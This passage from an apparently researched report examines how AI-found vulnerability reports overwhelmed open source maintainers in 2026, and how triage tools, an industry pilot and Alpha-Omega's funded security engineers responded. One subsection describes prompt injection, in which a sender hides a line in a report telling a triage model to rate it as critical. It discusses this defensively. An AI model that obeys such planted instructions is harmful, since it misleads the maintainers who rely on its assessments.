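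Stenberg's and Tarreau's accounts are a useful check because neither man was promoting the grant. Curl belongs to no company or umbrella organisation, and support contracts pay for some of its developers. Both men confirmed that reports had increased and become more accurate, but they too work on famous projects. Nobody surveyed maintainers about the grant that month. In the 2024 study, maintainers most often asked for help with analysis and triage, which supports part of what Kroah-Hartman said. But the study predates the surge of accurate AI reports, so it can't show whether small projects now need help with fixes even more.

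### Whether the needs lasted

By May, kernel maintainers were struggling with accurate reports that told them nothing new. Linus Torvalds complained about duplicates that month in a message that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quoted, saying that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or pointing out that a fix already existed. According to the kernel's new documentation, most of the bugs people sent to the security team's private list were ordinary ones that the senders had mistaken for vulnerabilities. Rather than slop, both complaints were about duplicate or misdirected reports of bugs that were often real.

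Torvalds argued that a bug found with AI is hardly secret, since other people have probably found it too. The documentation therefore told senders to report such bugs directly to the relevant maintainers and include steps they had tested for reproducing the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. The kernel project updated its reporting rules again in November. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explained that secrecy only delayed the fix because so many people were finding the same bugs.

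In *Daniel's week* of 18 May, Stenberg reported that curl had received 18 new security reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months. By the end of the month, the project was averaging more than one a day, and he was spending almost all his working time on them. Asked what would help, he said he wanted the companies that use curl to pay for more developers, and didn't mention better filters. He didn't expect the companies to do it.

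The pressure continued into August, when OpenSSL's team told Poireault it was receiving roughly 70 messages a month, nearly eight times as many as before. The count includes enquiries as well as reports, and the team did not give the share that led to a fix. It is therefore good evidence that the team had more to read and sort, but it doesn't show how many more fixes the team had to make.

Kroah-Hartman's claim that the kernel could cope held up only partly. A chart he published in August, described by the Russian site Linux.org.ru in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), showed that each kernel release usually fixed about 500 CVEs, but that the number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with Linux 7.2. The team was still functioning, since it had tripled its fixes, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities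 per release* quoted maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". There was some relief by November, when Tom's Hardware reported Torvalds as saying that AI fixes had driven most of the progress in the latest kernel.

Curl, with far fewer people, was still looking for ways to cope. Since 26 October it has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admitted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw and doesn't reduce the work each report takes. He hoped to spread that work among more people, because all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded. They couldn't safely ignore the reports. One from a researcher at Anthropic in September described a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine.

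## Tools for sorting and fixing vulnerability reports

By the spring of 2026, curl and Linux kernel maintainers needed help both reading vulnerability reports and fixing the flaws described in the good ones. Few tools do both well. Triage alone involves several tasks, and AI is much better at some than at others.

### The jobs within triage

A project can **filter senders** before anyone reads their reports. Node.js takes reports through HackerOne, and around the start of 2026 it began to require a minimum "Signal" score, which reflects how a sender's earlier reports fared. According to OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It’s time to step up*, Node.js had just received over 30 reports in a month, compared with three in the same month a year earlier. The rule needs no AI and takes maintainers no time to apply. But it is based on the sender's record instead of the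 report's content, so it can shut out a newcomer who has found a real vulnerability. Node.js lets such people ask for help in the foundation's Slack.

The filter doesn't seem to have stopped the surge. In its security update for the second quarter, OpenJS Foundation (2026) counted 65 reports to Node.js in March alone. As AI-generated reports improve, a sender's record may also become less useful for judging whether their next report is true.

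**Removing duplicates** suits AI better, because a language model can recognise the same flaw in two descriptions that share hardly any words. This would help the kernel team, which kept receiving the same bugs from people using the same tools. Matching reports is harder when they describe crashes that look the same but have different causes. If a tool merges them, the maintainers may fix one flaw and close both reports. Someone who knows the code should check each match before either report is closed.

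To reproduce a flaw, an AI agent can install the affected version, follow the sender's steps and record what happens. Microsoft's MDASH system goes further by assigning scanning, debate, validation, deduplication and exploitation to separate agents, so one of them has to find out whether an attacker could really use the flaw (InfoQ, 2026). In Microsoft's own tests, it found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. The figures don't measure how many false vulnerabilities it also reported.

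Node.js also made this job easier without AI by requiring people who send reports to supply their examples in JavaScript. Maintainers previously had to translate some from Python or other languages before they could start.

A team may be able to reproduce a flaw that its project isn't responsible for, so someone must **judge its severity against the threat model**. Under Node.js's threat model, data from the network is untrusted, but the operating system and the developer's own code are trusted. Rafael Gonzaga, who runs the project's security releases, built a tool that compares each report with this threat model, past CVEs and common types of weakness, then gives a confidence score and an estimate of severity. An AI model can do this well when the project has written clear rules. Where it hasn't, the maintainers have to decide what they promise their users, which the code may not show.

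Finally, a tool can **draft a fix**. This is remediation rather than sorting, but the same tools increasingly do both. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (May 2026) described AI as good enough to speed up security analysis and the planning of fixes, though "not foolproof". A draft can save a maintainer from writing a fix from scratch, but the maintainer must still check that it removes the cause of the flaw and doesn't break programs that depend on the old behaviour. The second check is hard because those programs may belong to thousands of strangers.

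### What sorting costs, and when fixing costs more

Checking 100 reports would take 200 to 800 hours, based on Robinson's figure of two to eight hours each. If only five are valid, as Gascon's figure for Lodash implies, that is 40 to 160 hours per valid report. At $60 an hour, the whole $12.5 million would pay for checking roughly 26,000 to 104,000 reports.

The OpenJS Foundation gave a less extreme figure, saying it rejects 70 to 90% of reports about Lodash and Express, a framework for web servers. At Robinson's rate, finding one valid report would take about seven to 80 hours of checking.

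The next table shows what happens as reports improve. It uses five hours for checking a report, the middle of Robinson's range, and ten hours for writing, testing and releasing a fix. The ten hours are only an illustration, since some fixes take minutes and others weeks. The last column shows the effect of a hypothetical filter that removes 80% of the invalid reports and no valid ones.

| Valid reports out of 100 | Hours spent checking | Hours spent fixing | Hours the filter saves |
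|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 50 | 380 (69% of all the work) |
| 15 | 500 | 150 | 340 (52%) |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 200 (20%) |
| 75 | 500 | 750 | 100 (8%) |

With five valid reports, the filter removes most of the work. With 75, about the share Kroah-Hartman gave in August for the best models, it hardly helps. A tool that halved the time needed for each fix would help more when more reports were valid, saving 25 hours in the top row and 375 in the bottom one. In the spring, 15–16% of curl's reports were valid, so a filter would still have been very useful even though the reports had improved so much.

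Fixes are falling behind reports even at Trail of Bits, a security company that writes patches as well as reporting bugs in open source projects. By about August 2026 it had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. The projects had merged 466 fixes, fewer than a quarter of that total, and another 213 were waiting for a decision. The company labels the remaining 1,357 "reported + confirmed", which presumably means they had no fix on offer yet. Not all of these still need a fix, because the total includes reports closed during triage.

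Some of the delay comes from a project's own testing and release process, not from AI. Node.js used to lock down its test servers before a security release, and nobody could test a private fix until then. Fixes that contributors had written weeks earlier would fail just before the release. In the second quarter, the project restricted who could see the test servers, so that contributors could test a patch on the day a report arrived. It also cut the release process from 36 steps to seven. Changes like these help with every valid report, whether a person or an AI found the vulnerability.

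### Winser's plan for tools that maintainers control

Alpha-Omega's first objective for the grant was for maintainers to use AI on their own code, and Winser explained on OpenSSF's podcast how he expected them to do it. He said they should have tools "that they control that are on their terms". Security experts could supply the instructions, and maintainers would adapt them to their own code. He argued that if a project had already fixed all its vulnerabilities, the many people who search it with chatbots would find nothing.

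The plan has practical advantages because maintainers know which behaviour is deliberate. Outsiders often have no threat model, and Winser said that even their patches usually lack context. Maintainers can also run the scan in a quiet week and look at ten findings instead of 100, whereas outsiders send reports whenever they like.

But Winser was too optimistic about what outsiders would do next. Fixing real flaws reduces the number of true reports, but chatbots can also invent flaws. Maintainers of a project with no vulnerabilities left would still have to read every report they received, even though all of them would be wrong. Maintainers would also have to repeat their scans, because new code can introduce flaws and newer models can find ones that earlier scans missed. Winser said that models were changing about every six months and the tools around them about every 18 days.

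He admitted that his plan was "not zero work", but he hoped that maintainers would feel more in charge of the work. That is a reasonable thing to want for volunteers, though it wouldn't give them more time.

#### Why not let AI read the inbox?

People had suggested to Winser that AI could triage the reports. He objected that this invites **prompt injection**, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The model receives its owner's instructions and the sender's report as one stream of text, and it can't reliably identify which instructions to follow. A sender might add a line telling the model to rate the report as critical.

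The damage a successful trick could do depends on what the tool is allowed to do. Gonzaga's tool produces a score for a human to consider, so a trick might waste a few hours or push a bad report up the queue. The damage would be far worse if the tool could run a sender's code, close other people's reports or read private messages about unfixed flaws. Winser's objection is therefore a strong argument against letting AI act alone on an inbox, but a weaker one against using AI to advise the person reading it.

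His own plan carries some of the same risk, since an attacker could also hide instructions in source code. That is harder than hiding them in a report, because maintainers review code changes, while anyone can send a report. The risk is still a good reason to limit what a scanner can do.

### What maintainers can use so far

**Intended-use documents** are the simplest aid. Jacob Finkelman, a security engineer at the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, advises maintainers to write a sentence on what their project is and isn't for. Alpha-Omega summarised his advice as "a rough answer beats none", with a formal threat model to follow later if the maintainers want one. For example, the maintainers of a library that reads configuration files could write that it expects files from the program's owner and is not safe for files from strangers. A scanner that reads this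 sentence can drop reports of flaws that only a stranger's file could trigger.

In another summary of the post, Alpha-Omega said that such documents can "drastically reduce" low-quality reports. That may be true for senders whose tools read the document. People who never look at the project's pages will keep sending the same reports, though the document lets the maintainer reject them faster. A sentence takes minutes to write, so little is lost if the benefit is smaller than Alpha-Omega hopes.

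**Scrutineer**, Alpha-Omega's open source scanner, comes closest to Winser's plan. A user gives it the address of a project's code. The scanner collects any scope rules the project has published and drafts a provisional threat model, marking which parts are guesses. It then lists every place where the code does something an attacker might exploit, such as running a command or opening a file, and traces each one back to see whether hostile input could reach it. Findings that look serious go through a quick first check, which sorts them into true, false, already fixed or uncertain. Those that pass get a separate, more careful check.

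Scrutineer can also propose a small patch and estimate whether the change would break other software that uses the project. If it can't separate the dangerous use from the legitimate one, it is supposed to offer no patch. A person has to approve each stage before a report goes to a maintainer. To limit the harm from hostile code, each scan runs in an isolated container that cannot change the source and can contact only approved addresses. The program is free, but users must pay for their own access to Anthropic's Claude.

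Finkelman ran the scanner on more than 200 of the most important Rust packages in June. In the Rust Foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence*, he wrote that many of the reports were valid bugs and that he was working with the packages' owners to fix them. He didn't give a number, so we can't calculate how often the scanner was wrong. Triaging the results also exposed weaknesses in the scanner, so the team improved it and scanned some packages again. That supports the idea that maintainers will need to repeat their scans, and this work took a full-time engineer.

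The **Node.js skill library** helps with incoming reports. A "skill" is a set of written instructions for an AI model on how to do one task. Wagar-Dirks, in *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence*, wrote that Ulises Gascon had built more than 16 of them, covering the process from acknowledging a report to announcing the fix. Several AI models and a human also review each non-trivial security patch. The models do this "blind", presumably without seeing each other's comments. Gascon was to publish the library so that engineers in other ecosystems could adapt it.

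He was also to write standard answers to recurring claims, such as that deeply nested input can crash a program. These may save more time than the AI does, because maintainers can reuse an answer once they have settled the question. Gascon had built much of the system before his new post began, so the grant for the post mainly gives him time to improve and share it.

Kusari, a security company, offers **Kusari Inspector** free to all OpenSSF and Cloud Native Computing Foundation projects. It examines proposed code changes and does not sort vulnerability reports. According to TFiR's *AI Code Floods Open Source*, an interview with Robinson and Kusari co-founder Michael Lieberman, the tool first runs ordinary scanners that look for known kinds of mistakes and exposed passwords. It then removes obvious noise from the results and gives them, along with the code, to a language model to determine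 what is actually wrong.

This can prevent new flaws and catch malicious contributions. Lieberman said it had found small security problems in one maintainer's code after Claude had already checked it. He was describing his own product, and one case is little evidence of how often it helps. Developers whose libraries belong to neither foundation don't qualify for the free offer, and maintainers with a backlog of security reports would still need another way to clear it.

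**Access to advanced models** was mostly a plan in March. Robinson mentioned credits to both theCUBE and TFiR, and told TFiR that they would come from a fund the leading AI companies had created. Developers would get the credits as tokens, the units these companies use to charge for their models. One of Winser's goals was to give 10,000 projects early access to new models. He said he would be pretty happy with even 20% of his goals, which would mean 2,000 projects.

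The donors were also giving maintainers access to their own AI tools. GitHub already gave its Copilot Pro assistant, which can review code and help fix vulnerabilities, to maintainers of projects it called "impactful". In the autumn, Anthropic began offering free scans by its strongest models. Its staff had reviewed over 6,000 AI-generated reports by October, but this slowed delivery, so projects that sign up for the scans get the findings without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports. That recommendation excludes most of the people who were asking for help in March.

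#### Who paid for these tools

Only one of these efforts is clearly linked to the March grant. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* says that part of the $12.5 million pays for Finkelman's post. The grant therefore funds his scanning and, presumably, his advice on intended use. This doesn't mean that it paid for Scrutineer itself.

| Tool or offer | Who pays | Link to the March grant |
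|---|---|---|
| Advice on intended use | Alpha-Omega, through the Rust Foundation | Documented for the engineer's post |
| Scrutineer | Alpha-Omega, apparently; users pay for the AI model | None documented for building it |
| Node.js skill library | Alpha-Omega, through a grant for the engineer's post | Possible, but the announcement names only Alpha-Omega |
| Node.js rules for senders | No separate funding known | None documented |
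| Free Kusari Inspector | Unclear | None documented |
| Planned tokens for AI models | A fund created by AI companies | Likely, but Robinson did not name the grant |
| Copilot Pro for maintainers | GitHub | None documented |
| Anthropic's free scans | Anthropic | None documented |

Robinson spoke within weeks of the announcement and described the same donors, so his "fund" was almost certainly the March grant. But he was describing a plan, and he did not say how many tokens or developers it would involve. The grant's link to the Node.js case is less certain. Alpha-Omega paid for Gascon's post in the same programme as Finkelman's, but it could have used other money.

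### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft published results from a pilot in which people checked AI findings before reporting them to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) wrote in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the two companies started with thousands of findings but sent only 99 private reports, to six open source projects. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most about one finding in 20 became a report.

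The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 described the process in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out how to fix it. They wrote privately to the maintainers only after that. A researcher also checks every report from the Security Lab's own AI audits, according to Zorz's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026).

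The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. They include tools for processing images, running web servers and building AI agents. People download software connected with the projects more than 20 billion times a month. All six had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund.

By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in an official release.

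An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix, and that the checked reports made this much more efficient. That is less than Robinson's two to eight hours, but it covers only reading and understanding, and ImageMagick's maintainers have had plenty of practice. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now fixing vulnerabilities, which depended on the maintainers' limited time, rather than finding them.

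The results fit that remark. The researchers had already done the checking and suggested fixes, yet only a quarter of the completed fixes, and 14% of all the reports, had led to a release. Timing may partly explain this, since projects often collect several fixes for one release and some reports may have been recent. But the researchers' preparation clearly didn't remove the last stages of the work.

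The researchers' time is harder to judge. 蕃新聞 reported that the team spent about two days on manual checks for each project. If that means two days of one person's work, the six projects took around 96 hours, or about one hour per report. If all seven researchers worked for both days, the total was 672 hours, or almost seven hours per report. That is near the top of Robinson's range and would mean the pilot mostly moved the work from volunteers to Microsoft's staff, though this would still help the volunteers a great deal.

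It would also be hard to repeat for every project that needs it. At two days per project, a team of the same size would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 years, to reach the 10,000 projects in Alpha-Omega's plan. Better AI might shorten the manual checks, but these checks made the 99 reports worth reading.

The pilot doesn't show that AI can sort reports from strangers, because the companies looked for new flaws themselves. This gave six busy teams 99 more reports to handle, however well prepared those reports were. The companies also didn't compare these teams with similar ones that received raw findings, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 55 vulnerabilities the maintainers would have fixed anyway, or how much time the suggested fixes saved. The totals don't show how many of the other 44 reports the maintainers rejected and how many were still waiting, or whether any of the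 thousands of findings the researchers discarded were real flaws.

These were well-known projects that had already been through a security programme, and a project with one developer and no experience of security reports might do worse. Microsoft also had something to sell, since it announced a new version of the model, MAI Cyber 2, at the same time. Both companies are among the donors of the $12.5 million, but they ran the pilot with their own staff and Microsoft's model, and there is no documented link to the grant. Even so, the pilot is the best evidence so far of what small teams might gain if somebody else checked the reports first, and it suggests that Alpha-Omega would have to pay for people as well as tools.

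## Security engineers paid to work alongside maintainers

Alpha-Omega's Security Engineer in Residence (SEIR) programme began in May 2026, about six months before GitHub and Microsoft published the results of their pilot in November. The programme pays engineers to check and fix vulnerabilities. An organisation that supports open source projects hires each engineer on contract with a grant from Alpha-Omega. Alpha-Omega had funded security engineers at large foundations before, but it set up these posts to deal with the effects of AI.

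The first contracts were for six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six. It counts 11 "ecosystems" in the programme. Nine are programming languages or large pieces of software, usually including the packages people write for them: Rust, PHP, JavaScript and Node.js, Ruby, Perl, Erlang and Elixir, the website-building system Drupal, the operating system FreeBSD, and the Linux kernel. The other two are the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open source projects, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security reviews of other people's projects.

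### What the engineers do

The host organisations have used their grants in different ways. The Rust Foundation hired one full-time engineer, Jacob Finkelman. The Eclipse Foundation split its grant between an analyst who handles incoming reports and an engineer who builds AI tools for finding and sorting vulnerabilities. OSTIF has six researchers working full-time, according to Woeste's *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)*.

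Drupal's grant pays for part of four people's time. One writes fixes, two review them, and one looks after the systems that distribute the software. Farriss wrote in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that the work is split this way because Drupal doesn't let engineers approve their own fixes, so a single full-time engineer would probably have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them.

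Finkelman helped build a database for deciding which Rust packages to scan first for new flaws, as he explained in a post for the Rust Foundation. It includes each package's recent downloads, whether Rust's own code depends on it, and whether it uses "unsafe" code, which is exempt from some of the language's checks for memory errors. The database also records other people's scans, so that maintainers get fewer duplicate reports.

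After a scan, the engineer discards the false alarms, works out how serious the rest are and reports them to the maintainers. At the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, the engineers also check the proposed fix, sometimes write it themselves, and publish the CVE and the advisory. Reports from outsiders can go through the same steps. The Rust Foundation made Finkelman a contact for such reports and a go-between when a researcher finds something urgent.

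Maintainers keep control of their code, so they must still accept and release the fix. The engineer must also decide which bugs to keep secret until there is a fix and which to post publicly straight away, and Finkelman wrote that the choice wasn't always clear.

### How this differs from an audit, a bounty or a cash payment

An audit examines a chosen piece of software for a limited time and ends with a report. FreeBSD has used Alpha-Omega's money for both an audit and resident engineers. In 2024, FreeBSD had $137,500 to spend over about six months, according to its *Security Audits*. An outside security firm audited the subsystems bhyve, which runs virtual machines, and Capsicum, which restricts what a program may do. The money also paid developers to fix what the firm found and covered a review of how FreeBSD develops its software.

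In 2026 FreeBSD got $250,000 for another six months. The FreeBSD Foundation's *FreeBSD AI-assisted Vulnerability Discovery Project launch* said the money would put members of FreeBSD's own security team on fixed-term contracts. Kamdem, who wrote the announcement, said they would start with the kernel and move on to the rest of the system as time allowed. They may also automate some of the team's triage. The 2024 auditors probably got to know their two subsystems better than anyone can get to know a whole operating system in six months, but an audit can't help with reports that arrive after it ends.

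Alpha-Omega still pays for audits too. Woeste (2026) reported in mid-2026 that OSTIF, with Alpha-Omega, had published reviews of four Python libraries that quarter, including Requests and urllib3. Another five reviews or audits were under way.

A bug bounty gives strangers a reason to send doubtful reports, as curl's maintainers discovered. An engineer in residence earns the same for rejecting 20 bad reports as for finding one serious flaw, and so has no financial reason to exaggerate. The engineer is also available later to answer the maintainers' questions.

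A cash payment lets maintainers decide how to use their time, whereas a SEIR grant pays for security work that the host organisation has agreed with Alpha-Omega. In practice the two overlap. FreeBSD is paying its existing security team, and Farriss wrote that Drupal's grant subsidises reviewing that two team members would otherwise do as volunteers. The programme therefore pays a few experienced maintainers on central teams for their time, which nobody had promised in March. The author of a small Drupal add-on might get help from them but no money.

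### Whether the March grant pays for it

Among the hosts, only the Rust Foundation has said outright that the $12.5 million pays for its engineers. FreeBSD's announcement comes close. In it, Kamdem wrote that the project falls under a Linux Foundation security initiative and named the same seven donors as its funders, but did not mention the $12.5 million. The Eclipse Foundation introduced its award by noting that Alpha-Omega had announced new funding "earlier this year", probably the March grant.

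The other hosts credited Alpha-Omega without saying where it got the money. Citi also supports Alpha-Omega, and no source states that the March grant pays for the whole programme. But the programme fits the plan the donors described. In the Linux Foundation's press release, Anthropic's security chief, Vitaly Gudanets, said the best way to improve security was "to work directly with maintainers".

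The next table shows what seven hosts have published about their teams. The last row covers the rest of Alpha-Omega's 26 engineers.

| Ecosystem | Engineers | Working time | Stated link to the March grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 1 | Full-time | Part of the $12.5 million |
| Node.js | 1 | Unclear | None |
| Eclipse | 2 | Unclear | New funding announced "earlier this year" |
| Erlang and Elixir | 3 | 1.3 full-time posts in total | None |
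| FreeBSD | 3 | Part-time | The same seven donors |
| Drupal | 4 | Part-time | None |
| OSTIF | 6 | Full-time | None |
| PHP, Ruby, Perl and the Linux kernel | 6, by subtraction | Unclear | Unclear |

The total of 26 is lower than Alpha-Omega's figure in June, when Swillus wrote that it was deploying 30 paid experts. His list of ecosystems left out OSTIF and the Linux kernel. Without OSTIF's six researchers, the later count would be 20 at most, so the gap may be ten or more. Swillus may have counted planned posts, included coordinators as well as engineers, or included OSTIF's team without naming it. None of the sources explains the difference. The figure of 26 is safer to use because Alpha-Omega describes it as an actual count.

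FreeBSD's $250,000 gives a rough idea of the cost. If all 11 ecosystems received that much, a six-month round would cost $2.75 million. Two rounds a year would cost $5.5 million, or 44% of the March grant, so the whole grant would last a little over two years. The real grants surely vary, since OSTIF employs six people full-time and Rust employs one.

### What 26 engineers get done

Alpha-Omega projects that in six months the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings and answer about 380 requests for support from maintainers. It also expects about 2,500 "project engagements" and 570 guides, advisories and reusable workflows. Alpha-Omega scaled up these figures from surveys the engineers filled in, each covering two weeks, and warns that nobody has audited the totals.

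Six months contain 13 two-week periods, so the engineers must have reported roughly 560 findings and 29 requests for support in a typical survey. An unusually busy two weeks would therefore greatly affect the projection. The projected 7,300 findings come to about 47 a month for each of the 26 engineers.

That rate can't show how many vulnerabilities the engineers fixed. Alpha-Omega counts a finding if someone validated, triaged or remediated it, so a false report that took five minutes to reject may count as much as a fix that took two weeks. An engineer might also report the same finding twice, first after confirming it and again after fixing it. Many of the 26 engineers work part-time, so the rate per full-time post must be higher than 47.

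At Robinson's two to eight hours each, 47 findings would take 94 to 376 hours to check rigorously. A full-time month has about 165 hours, so the engineers could have checked most findings rigorously only if they usually worked near the fast end of his range, which would have left limited time for fixes. More likely, they dismissed many findings quickly.

The requests for support come to about 2.4 per engineer per month, or one for every 19 findings. This suggests that most of the work starts with the engineers' own scans and outsiders' reports rather than with maintainers asking for help. But a single request could cover a whole backlog, and some maintainers may not know whom to ask.

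### Drupal's 256 advisories

Drupal published 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months, according to Farriss's *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026). It had averaged eight a month earlier in the year, then published 28 in June, 48 in July and August combined, 74 in September and 106 in October.

Alpha-Omega says the funded team "successfully managed" this surge. Farriss reported that in its first six weeks the team contributed to more than ten advisories and CVEs and resolved ten security issues, when the proposal had promised at least eight in six months. One advisory concerned a critical flaw in Drupal's core software that an outsider had reported. The low target shows how badly the applicants had underestimated the surge. They had expected finding and fixing flaws to be the main job, but the more interesting problem was adapting Drupal's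 whole process to so many surprisingly good reports.

At least eight of the 20 Drupal advisories in two July batches offered no safe version to install. On 8 July, three of ten advisories told site owners to uninstall unsupported add-ons, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Advisories Flag Unsupported Projects, SQL Injection, and AI-Generated HTML* (2026). Another ten that month were split evenly between fixed and unsupported add-ons, as TheDropTimes' *Ten Drupal Contrib Advisories Split Between Fixes and Unsupported Projects* reported. In one advisory without a fix, *Powerful Surveys* (2026), the security team explained that the maintainer had not fixed a known problem and invited others to take over the add-on. Site owners are still better off knowing about the flaw, but they have to find a replacement.

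Even when a fix exists, releasing it can be slow. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes core security releases in November 2025 that needed 39 separate sets of changes and came out after the scheduled window. Drupal builds security releases on the previous release, not on its latest code, so that users get as few unrelated changes as possible, so maintainers have to prepare fixes separately for each supported version. Drupal's release managers calculated that six advisories across seven versions could require up to 86 sets of changes. This bottleneck is older than the programme, and a faster supply of fixes will make it worse.

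### Erlang's rise from one CVE to 80

Erlang is a language for systems that must keep running, such as telephone networks, and Elixir is a newer language built on the same foundations. Their surge began before the grant. In April, Peter Ullrich spent an afternoon at a conference using $10 worth of Claude to examine popular packages. He had no security experience, but in under half an hour he found a critical flaw in a library that many programs use to handle money, according to *BEAM There, Done That*, a podcast about these languages.

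Ullrich and Jonatan Männchen, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's head of security, then began searching the most important packages for vulnerabilities. The foundation's *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026) reports one CVE in January and 80 in August. It describes this as growth of 60% a month, but going from one to 80 in seven months takes about 87% a month. While the number was rising, a grant from Alpha-Omega funded both men as engineers in residence, along with a developer of Hex, the package registry.

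By early September, the team had scanned 100 of the 1,000 most used packages, plus core software such as Erlang itself. About a third of the findings were vulnerabilities, a third were ordinary bugs and a third were not real problems. That is a far better rate than Lodash's, where 5% of reports prove valid. Nearly half the scanned projects had vulnerabilities, and the work had led to more than 200 CVEs, some not yet public.

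The foundation did all this with the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff, which it said was "not enough". They would work about 215 hours a month, which is less than three hours for each of August's 80 CVEs, even if they spent no time on scanning or false findings. If the remaining 900 packages also averaged two CVEs each, they would add 1,800 more, almost two years' work at August's pace. Less popular packages may be smaller and have fewer flaws, but fewer people have probably checked them.

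The number of these CVEs partly reflects how hard the foundation has looked for flaws, since its own staff find many of them and it issues the CVE numbers. A foundation that never searched could have as many flaws in its software and report almost none.

### OSTIF's backlog and FreeBSD's patches

OSTIF said its six researchers had a backlog of about 450 reported issues in August. Woeste wrote that a person reviews each one, decides whether it is in scope for the project and checks any proposed fix. At two to eight hours each, the first check of all 450 would take the team four to 15 weeks if nothing new arrived. Without figures for other months, it's impossible to tell whether the backlog was shrinking.

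FreeBSD's engineers use AI to find and analyse flaws but write every patch by hand. Kamdem did not explain the rule. One advantage is that the person who writes a patch has to understand it, which matters in a kernel, where a small mistake can crash the whole machine. The drawback is that a better AI model will give the team more flaws to fix without helping it write patches faster. Companies that use FreeBSD have offered to help. Netflix will help test changes, especially to networking code, and NetApp and Verisign will help test patches and choose where to look for flaws.

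### What a rising number of advisories means

Drupal and Erlang usually publish an advisory once a flaw has been fixed, so a higher count normally means that more flaws have been found and fixed. But it doesn't show whether fixes are keeping up with discoveries. Suppose a team confirms 20 flaws in one month and fixes ten, then confirms 100 the next month and fixes 50. Its advisories have risen fivefold, but the number of known flaws waiting for a fix has gone from ten to 60.

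Something similar happened in Erlang, where Ullrich had found about twice as many vulnerabilities as had become public at that point, according to *BEAM There, Done That*. Some delay before disclosure is normal because maintainers need time to write a fix, but the delay is more dangerous now that an attacker could find the same flaws in an afternoon for $10.

A rising count might also have little to do with the engineers. CVEs for all software more than doubled over the year, according to Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers. But Drupal's monthly average rose about sixfold, starting in the month the funded team began work. The team may have found and processed many more flaws, or outsiders may have used AI tools to look for flaws in Drupal's add-ons. Drupal would have to publish who found each flaw and who fixed it before anyone could tell.

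A falling count would be just as ambiguous, because the engineers might have found most of the old flaws or might have run out of money and stopped looking. The Eclipse Foundation has promised never to judge success by "vulnerability counts for their own sake". It wants to measure trust, accuracy and practical reduction of risk, but did not explain how. It would help to know how many confirmed flaws are waiting for a fix at the end of each month, and how long a typical fix takes. Both are simpler to measure, and Alpha-Omega could ask for them in its grantees' monthly reports.

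### People or tools?

Tools speed up only some steps of security work, though they seem better value for a fund that wants to reach 10,000 projects. If Alpha-Omega had given Drupal only a scanner, the volunteers who review fixes would have had a longer queue. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation argued that it needed its own staff because the work takes specialised knowledge and judgement, and because someone has to be accountable for information about unfixed flaws.

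Paying engineers can also produce tools, often ones that suit the project better. Drupal's team has written five sets of instructions for AI models and rules that help a code scanner recognise common mistakes. It also used an AI model on its own machines to label about 40,000 old security emails and flag duplicates, so the sensitive messages never left Drupal's control. The engineers working on Erlang twice replaced their system for handling reports within a few months as the volume grew, a pace an outside supplier might have struggled to match.

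The engineers also share what they make. OSTIF gave Drupal its method for separating real findings from noise, and Drupal now uses it on incoming reports. Projects can get both people and tools. FreeBSD gets free access to AI models while its grant pays for staff, and Anthropic provided AI tools for Drupal's team.

### A small project outside the programme

A C library that reads image files might have one maintainer, who works on it in the evenings, and belong to no foundation, even though thousands of programs include it. If ten vulnerability reports arrive in a month, checking them could take 20 to 80 hours. None of the language or project foundations in the programme has an engineer whose job is to help this maintainer.

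OSTIF is the most likely to help this maintainer, since Woeste wrote that its team focuses on "edge cases and undersupported projects". But the team has only six researchers. If each spent one week on each project, they could help about 156 projects in six months, fewer than a third of the 500 that Kroah-Hartman was worried about. If OSTIF can't help, the maintainer can use what the engineers have published, such as Ulises Gascon's guide to handling reports or Finkelman's advice on describing a project's intended use. These are free and should save some time, but the maintainer still has to do the checking and fixing alone.

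Small projects inside a funded ecosystem don't always get much more help. Engineers start with the most popular packages, and the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation said that a lack of resources was limiting its scans beyond the top 100. The Rust Foundation invited the maintainers of widely used packages to get in touch, and said it was especially keen to hear from those with "bandwidth to collaborate". An engineer with six months to show results has good reason to prefer those maintainers, but the most overworked ones have no time to collaborate. A Drupal add-on can become unsupported if its maintainer doesn't respond at all. Drupal's security team can warn users, but it doesn't take over every abandoned project.

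### When the contract ends

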